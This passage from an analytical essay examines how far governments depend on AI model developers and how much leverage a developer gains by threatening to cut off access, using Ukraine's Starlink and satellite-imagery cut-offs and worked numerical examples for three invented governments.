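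Staff also adapt to the particular model they use. The heaviest users write long instructions that work well with it and learn where they can trust it, so those who benefit most from the model are also hurt most by losing it. Meanwhile, the ministry may have moved or dismissed the clerks who used to do the work, leaving nobody who remembers how to do it by hand. A ruler who replaces reluctant officials with a hosted model therefore becomes more dependent on its host.

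A government's dependence is likely to be deepest where it uses the model as an agent. Someone using a chatbot can notice a poor answer and ask again, but an agent may carry out 50 steps before anyone looks. If the old model gets each step right 99 per cent of the time, it completes all 50 without an error about 61 per cent of the time. A substitute that is right 97 per cent of the time at each step does so only about 22 per cent of the time. Two models that seem nearly equal in conversation can therefore differ greatly as agents, and a ministry may have to redesign the whole procedure to use the weaker one. Agents also need permission to open files and change records, and security officials may have granted it for only one model.

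### How governments reduce it

Michael said that, regardless of its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", and that it should use several suppliers. A second supplier is useful only if its model already has security approval and has passed tests on the ministry's own work, and if staff know how to use it. An unused contract saves some paperwork but little time. Switching real work to the backup for a day every few months would show whether it can take over.

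If the ministry from the earlier example had a tested open-weight model on its own servers, it could even reduce the loss it is threatened with to less than the value of its programme.

| Preparation | Loss while cut off | Switching cost | Lasting loss | Threatened loss | Chance needed before it gives up a programme worth 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 × 6 months = 30 | 4 | 6 | 40 | Above 25% |
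| A second supplier that can take over in a month | 5 × 1 month = 5 | 4 | 3 | 12 | Above 83% |
| A tested open-weight copy that can take over in six days | 5 × 0.2 months = 1 | 1 | 6 | 8 | No chance is high enough |

Using two American suppliers protects a foreign government from a dispute with either company but not from an order by the US government, as the June 2026 directive showed. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that open weights are a more capable but also more politically exposed hedge than people usually assume. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and a government that will not use them has to use American ones, which are about three months further behind.

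A contract that guarantees access lowers the other half of the formula, the likelihood that the developer carries out the threat, because breaking the contract would be expensive. The threatened loss stays at 40. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that allied governments and businesses had no contractual remedy when they lost Anthropic's newest models in June. Compensation would have helped them, but a promise from Anthropic could not have overridden the order. A foreign government that wants guaranteed access therefore needs a promise from the developer's government as well.

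Purchases of servers, security approval for a second model and drills with the backup are better evidence of these preparations than a minister's statement that the country depends on nobody. Woodward and Rogoyski think most states can realistically control where models run and who governs them, but not train leading models at the pace of the front-runners. A government that claims to be building a national replacement may therefore remain dependent for longer than one that has quietly downloaded a model developed elsewhere.

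### Two cut-offs in Ukraine

No public account describes an army losing its AI model during a battle, but Ukraine has twice lost other foreign services while fighting Russia.

In 2022 much of the Ukrainian army communicated through Starlink, a satellite internet service owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Reuters reported in July 2025 that Musk had told staff to cut coverage in parts of Ukraine in late September 2022, including around Kherson, where Ukrainian troops were advancing. At least a hundred terminals lost service. Units lost contact with one another, drones stopped sending pictures, and an attempt to surround Russian troops at Beryslav stalled. SpaceX disputed the report.

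Nobody has publicly established how long the cut-off lasted. The Financial Times reported on 7 October 2022 that troops had been losing their connections near the front in the preceding weeks, which suggests it lasted days or weeks. Ukraine retook Beryslav and the city of Kherson in November, so the cut-off seems to have delayed the advance without preventing it. The cut-off came with no public demand that Ukraine could have met to get the service back.

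In June 2023 the Pentagon announced a contract for Starlink in Ukraine. The New York Times reported that it covered 400 to 500 new terminals and let the Pentagon, rather than SpaceX, decide their coverage. This made it less likely that Musk would suddenly cut off those terminals, but it left Ukraine dependent on the US government.

The other cut-off came from Washington in early March 2025, when the United States paused military aid and intelligence sharing after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky. It also suspended Ukraine's accounts on a US government system that distributes commercial satellite pictures, as the imagery company Maxar confirmed on 7 March. On 11 March, Ukraine accepted an American proposal for a 30-day ceasefire and the United States agreed to lift the pause at once, so Ukraine was without the pictures for less than a week.

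The formula fits this case fairly well. Washington had already carried out its threat, and Ukraine would have needed far longer than a week to replace what it had lost. France was sharing its own intelligence, and Ukraine could use radar pictures from the Finnish company ICEYE, but these replaced only part of what it had lost. The demand was also fairly easy to accept, since the ceasefire would take effect only if Russia agreed. But Ukraine had lost weapons deliveries and other intelligence at the same time, so losing the pictures alone might not have been enough to make it agree. The formula also doesn't account for whether a state deserves the loss, and in this case Ukraine was defending itself against an invasion.

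Ukraine kept using the service in both cases. It still relied on tens of thousands of Starlink terminals in 2025, when Eutelsat, the main European alternative, had fewer than 1,000 there. A state replacing a satellite network has to wait for someone to build and launch another. A ministry with an ordinary 1-gigabit connection could download the 1.4 terabytes of Kimi K3 in a little over three hours, though it would still need machines to run it and months of testing and retraining.

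## Three governments assessed step by step

This section applies the questions and the formula together to three invented governments. Arland sends surveillance data to a foreign developer's API. Sevria runs a sealed copy of a model from a developer in its own country. Orvana runs an open-weight model on its own chips. The figures are illustrative and in US dollars.

In each country the security services also use the model to profile people who organise protests. The developer demands that each government end the programme, whichever model it uses. Each government values the programme at 50 million, so it should give in only if the developer's leverage is worth more than that.

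The calculations assume a one-in-five chance that the developer carries out its threat, which is a guess. Anthropic says it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue to cut off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party, so developers do sometimes act at a real cost. But a ministry can retaliate in ways that a company cannot.

### Arland rents a foreign model

The developer holds the weights and runs the machines. Arland's interior ministry signed the standard contract, so the developer keeps requests for 30 days and could read what the police sent last month. It can close the account within minutes, and it can change or retire the model. If the weights leaked, it would lose these controls but could still withhold later versions.

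Arland cannot command a foreign company. It could fine the developer's local office, but the developer's home government has far more power over it.

The ministry would lose 40 million dollars a month without the model, about the cost of paying 10,000 clerks 4,000 dollars each. Replacing it would take six months, slightly less than the Pentagon took to replace Claude. Switching would cost 60 million, and a weaker substitute would cost another 50 million over the following years.

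- Loss while cut off: 40 million × 6 = 240 million
- Threatened loss: 240 + 60 + 50 = 350 million
- Leverage: 350 million × 1/5 = 70 million

Since 70 million is more than 50 million, Arland should end the programme. But if Arland puts the chance of action below one in seven, it should refuse.

Advance notice also reduces leverage. If the developer gave three months' warning and Arland did half the replacement work while the old model still ran, Arland would go without a model for three months instead of six. The threatened loss would fall to 230 million and leverage to 46 million, so Arland would keep the programme.

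### Sevria runs a sealed copy

A contractor runs Sevria's model on a military network that the developer cannot reach, so the developer cannot see requests or stop any use of the model. If the same weights leaked, Sevria would gain little because it already has a working copy.

The developer can refuse to supply the next version. Sevria's army also uses the model to look for weaknesses in its own networks, so an old version becomes a bigger problem as attackers get better ones. Going without new versions costs Sevria 5 million in the first month, and the monthly loss grows by 5 million each month. After six months Sevria moves to another supplier and has the same switching cost and lasting loss as Arland.

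- Loss from missing new versions: 5 + 10 + 15 + 20 + 25 + 30 = 105 million
- Threatened loss: 105 + 60 + 50 = 215 million
- Leverage: 215 million × 1/5 = 43 million

Sevria should keep its programme, although the margin is small. Both halves of the calculation may also flatter the developer.

The rising loss fits cyber defence. If the army used the model only to sort reports, an ageing model might cost it half a million in the first month, with the monthly loss growing by half a million each month, for a total of 10.5 million over six months. The army would then have no reason to switch, and leverage would be about 2 million.

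The chance of action may also be lower than one in five, because the developer's customer is a government that can act against it. The judges who upheld the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic took seriously the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation, according to Federal Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). A developer in Sevria would have to expect its own courts to see a refusal the same way.

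### Orvana downloaded its model

Orvana's interior ministry has the model's weights and runs them on its own chips. The developer can't see what the ministry does with the model and may not know that Orvana uses it. The developer can only stop publishing new versions, and it would have to stop for everyone.

Orvana could then move to another developer's open-weight model, and there are usually several to choose from. Tunguz (2026), an investor who follows the market, reports that in July 2026 Thinking Machines and Moonshot released large open-weight models a day apart, and Alibaba previewed another large model three days later. Orvana already has the servers and engineers, so suppose that retesting and rewriting its instructions costs 10 million and that the new model is slightly worse, causing a lasting loss of 5 million. The threatened loss is then 15 million, but leverage is 3 million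 at most because a developer is unlikely to abandon open releases over one customer.

In exchange for this independence, Orvana does have to use a weaker model than it could rent. The lag also varies by task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of reasoning about photos of furniture assembly, compared with an average of four months on general ability. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, warns that a single figure for the gap hides which abilities the models have, so Orvana would have to test them on its own languages and records. But Orvana bears this loss whatever the developer does, so nobody can use it as a threat.

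Orvana could use released weights for hacking as well as clerical work. Epoch AI also found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates. The attacks needed one click from the victim and cost roughly $1,000 each. A police force could use a similar attack to break into an activist's computer, and GLM-5.3's developer couldn't cut off its access because the force could run the model on its own machines.

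| Millions of dollars | Arland | Sevria | Orvana |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss before the replacement is ready | 240 | 105 | 0 |
| Switching cost | 60 | 60 | 10 |
| Lasting loss | 50 | 50 | 5 |
| Threatened loss | 350 | 215 | 15 |
| Leverage at a one-in-five chance | 70 | 43 | 3 |

### A second supplier

Suppose Arland has already approved and tested a rival's model that is nearly as good. Arland can switch to it in one month, and the lasting loss falls to 25 million. The threatened loss is 40 + 60 + 25 = 125 million, and leverage drops to 25 million. Arland's developer now has less leverage than Sevria's, even though it can switch off its model and Sevria's developer cannot.

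With the other costs unchanged, Arland should refuse the demand once it can replace the model in less than 3.5 months. If it can do so in less than about 2.6 months, the order reverses and its developer has less leverage than Sevria's.

If Sevria also has a second supplier, its threatened loss falls to 5 + 60 + 25, or 90 million, and leverage falls to 18 million. This restores the original order, but neither government has much reason to give in.

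A substitute model has to be approved for the network where the work happens. OpenAI and xAI already held Pentagon contracts when the department's dispute with Anthropic broke out in February 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that their models joined GenAI.mil, the department's unclassified portal, only on 31 August. For about six months, then, an assessor could not have counted those contracts as ready substitutes on that portal.

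A supplier that starts with no clearance could take much longer. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that Anthropic received its top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. If Sevria had to wait that long for a replacement, its monthly loss would reach 40 million in the eighth month. We assume it would then stay there, because Sevria would lose that much with no model at all. The threatened loss would be 690 million, and the developer's leverage would be 138 million, almost twice that of Arland's developer. Sevria's developer has more leverage than Arland's if Sevria needs more than nine and a half months to get a replacement.

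### A leak

Now suppose the weights of Arland's model leak to the public. Arland needs a month to get a copy running on its own servers and loses 40 million in the meantime. It still spends 60 million on switching, and its lasting loss is still 50 million, now because its copy never improves. Leverage falls from 70 million to 30 million, below Sevria's 43 million.

A leak helps Sevria only if the leaked version is newer than the one it has. If a new version leaks after three months and Sevria installs it at once, its monthly losses start again from 5 million. Its losses over the six months then total 60 million instead of 105 million, and leverage is 34 million, which still reverses the order, but narrowly.

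### Every supplier makes the same demand

If all the closed developers insist that the profiling stop, Arland could keep the programme only by rebuilding its system around open weights. Suppose that takes eight months and doubles the lasting loss to 100 million. The threatened loss is then 320 + 60 + 100, or 480 million, and leverage is 96 million.

For Sevria the sum is 180 + 60 + 100, or 340 million, which gives leverage of 68 million. The order stays the same, but Sevria should now end its programme. Developers that stay united can therefore change a government's decision even if they cannot switch anything off.

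It is hard to count on every supplier refusing. Hours before Anthropic's deadline in February 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he shared Anthropic's red lines, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI says it shares Anthropic's 'red lines' over military AI use* (2026). OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon that day and, according to Scientific American, added surveillance limits only after staff and the public protested. An assessor should look for matching contract terms before assuming that all suppliers will refuse.

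Orvana is barely affected. Developers could train the same refusal into future open-weight models, but its engineers could train it out again.

### A home government forbids the cut-off

The developer's home government may order the developer to keep serving Arland so that Arland remains an ally. Suppose this reduces the chance of a cut-off to one in fifty, since the developer could still defy the order or win in court. Arland still has 350 million at stake, but leverage is only 7 million, far below Sevria's 43 million.

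In Sevria the customer is the home government. If it forces its developer to hand over new versions, and the chance of refusal again falls to one in fifty, the developer's leverage is 4.3 million. Arland's developer would then have more than sixteen times as much. The same legal power therefore reverses the order in one case and widens the gap in the other.

The developer's home government can also order a cut-off that the developer does not want. Arland would still lose money, but that government would hold any leverage. The loss might be much smaller than 350 million. The US order that stopped Anthropic's two newest models in June 2026 ended after 18 days, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Arland would lose 24 million in 18 days, and it would be unlikely to spend 60 million on switching if it expected the service back that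 soon.

### A demand in the middle of a crackdown

Protests spread in Arland, and the police need the model more. Being without it would cost 120 million a month for two months, instead of 40 million. This raises the loss while cut off to 400 million, the threatened loss to 510 million and leverage to 102 million, the highest leverage for Arland in any of these cases.

However, the profiling programme is also worth more to a ruler who fears losing power. If its value rises from 50 million to 300 million, Arland should refuse unless it thinks the chance of a cut-off is above 59 per cent. Although the developer has more leverage than before, its demand is less likely to succeed than it would have been in a quiet month.

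The developer may also hesitate to act. After the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, the company's chief executive said it was a priority that American forces not lose the tool, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). A company that disapproved of a crackdown might feel no duty to keep serving the forces involved, but it would still worry about the ambulance service that uses the same account. If the chance that the developer acts fell to one in ten, leverage would be 51 million.

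Sevria's sealed copy would keep working throughout, and missing a new version for two months would make little difference to the police. Leverage in Sevria therefore stays at 43 million.

### Which changes reverse the order

| Leverage in millions of dollars | Arland | Sevria | Orvana | Is the order reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 70 | 43 | 3 | |
| Only Arland has a second supplier | 25 | 43 | 3 | Yes |
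| Arland and Sevria both have one | 25 | 18 | 3 | No |
| Sevria needs 18 months to replace its model | 70 | 138 | 3 | Yes |
| Arland's model leaks | 30 | 43 | 3 | Yes |
| Every supplier makes the same demand | 96 | 68 | 3 | No |
| Arland's supplier may not cut it off | 7 | 43 | 3 | Yes |
| Sevria forces its developer to supply it | 70 | 4.3 | 3 | No |
| The demand comes during a crackdown | 102 | 43 | 3 | No |

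Orvana stays last in every row. Its position would change only if nearly all open-weight developers stopped publishing. Its copy would then age like Sevria's, and it might eventually lose the same 215 million, but no single developer could make that threat. A government might come closer, because the best open-weight models are Chinese and an order from Beijing against publishing weights would remove several of Orvana's options at once.

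### Signs that an assessment has gone wrong

An assessor who has done these sums should keep checking them against what the governments do.

- Requests about protesters disappear from Arland's account, but the police go on arresting organisers at the same rate. The ministry has probably moved the profiling to an open-weight model and kept the API for everything else. The developer has changed where the work happens without ending it.
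- The estimate for Arland covers the whole ministry, but the developer would only suspend one police unit. When Microsoft acted against an Israeli intelligence unit, the protest group No Azure for Apartheid pointed out that the "vast majority" of the company's contract with the military remained intact, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. If the suspended unit accounted for a tenth of Arland's loss, leverage would be 7 million at the same chance of action, though a developer might be readier to take such a small step.
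- Arland starts copying its files elsewhere while it is still negotiating. Israeli officials said that the intelligence unit had expected Microsoft's decision, had backed up its data and suffered no operational damage, according to Berger (2025), in *Microsoft’s Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech’s Intermediary Role*. They had reason to play down the harm, and Israel Hayom (2025) reported that the unit had lost AI analysis tools and would need time to move to another cloud. Six months is still too long an estimate for a customer that has already begun to leave.
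- Arland's new contract stores no requests, but the assessor still uses one in five. That figure assumes the developer finds out about the profiling. If it would find out only half the time, the chance is one in ten and leverage is 35 million, too little to make Arland stop.
- Someone expects screens in Sevria to go blank after a termination letter. They have probably charged Sevria 40 million a month from the first day, which gives 70 million of leverage instead of 43 million.
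- Sevria's army declines a new version that it could have had, or goes a year without asking for one. The old model must be good enough for its work, so the rising monthly losses are too high.
- Orvana's ministry is paying API bills. Its officials may be sending their hardest work to a hosted model because the local one cannot do it. That part of the work needs an assessment like Arland's, and the 3 million covers only the rest.
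- Orvana's "own" chips turn out to be in a foreign company's data centre. The model's developer still has almost no leverage, but the company that owns the building can turn off the machines.
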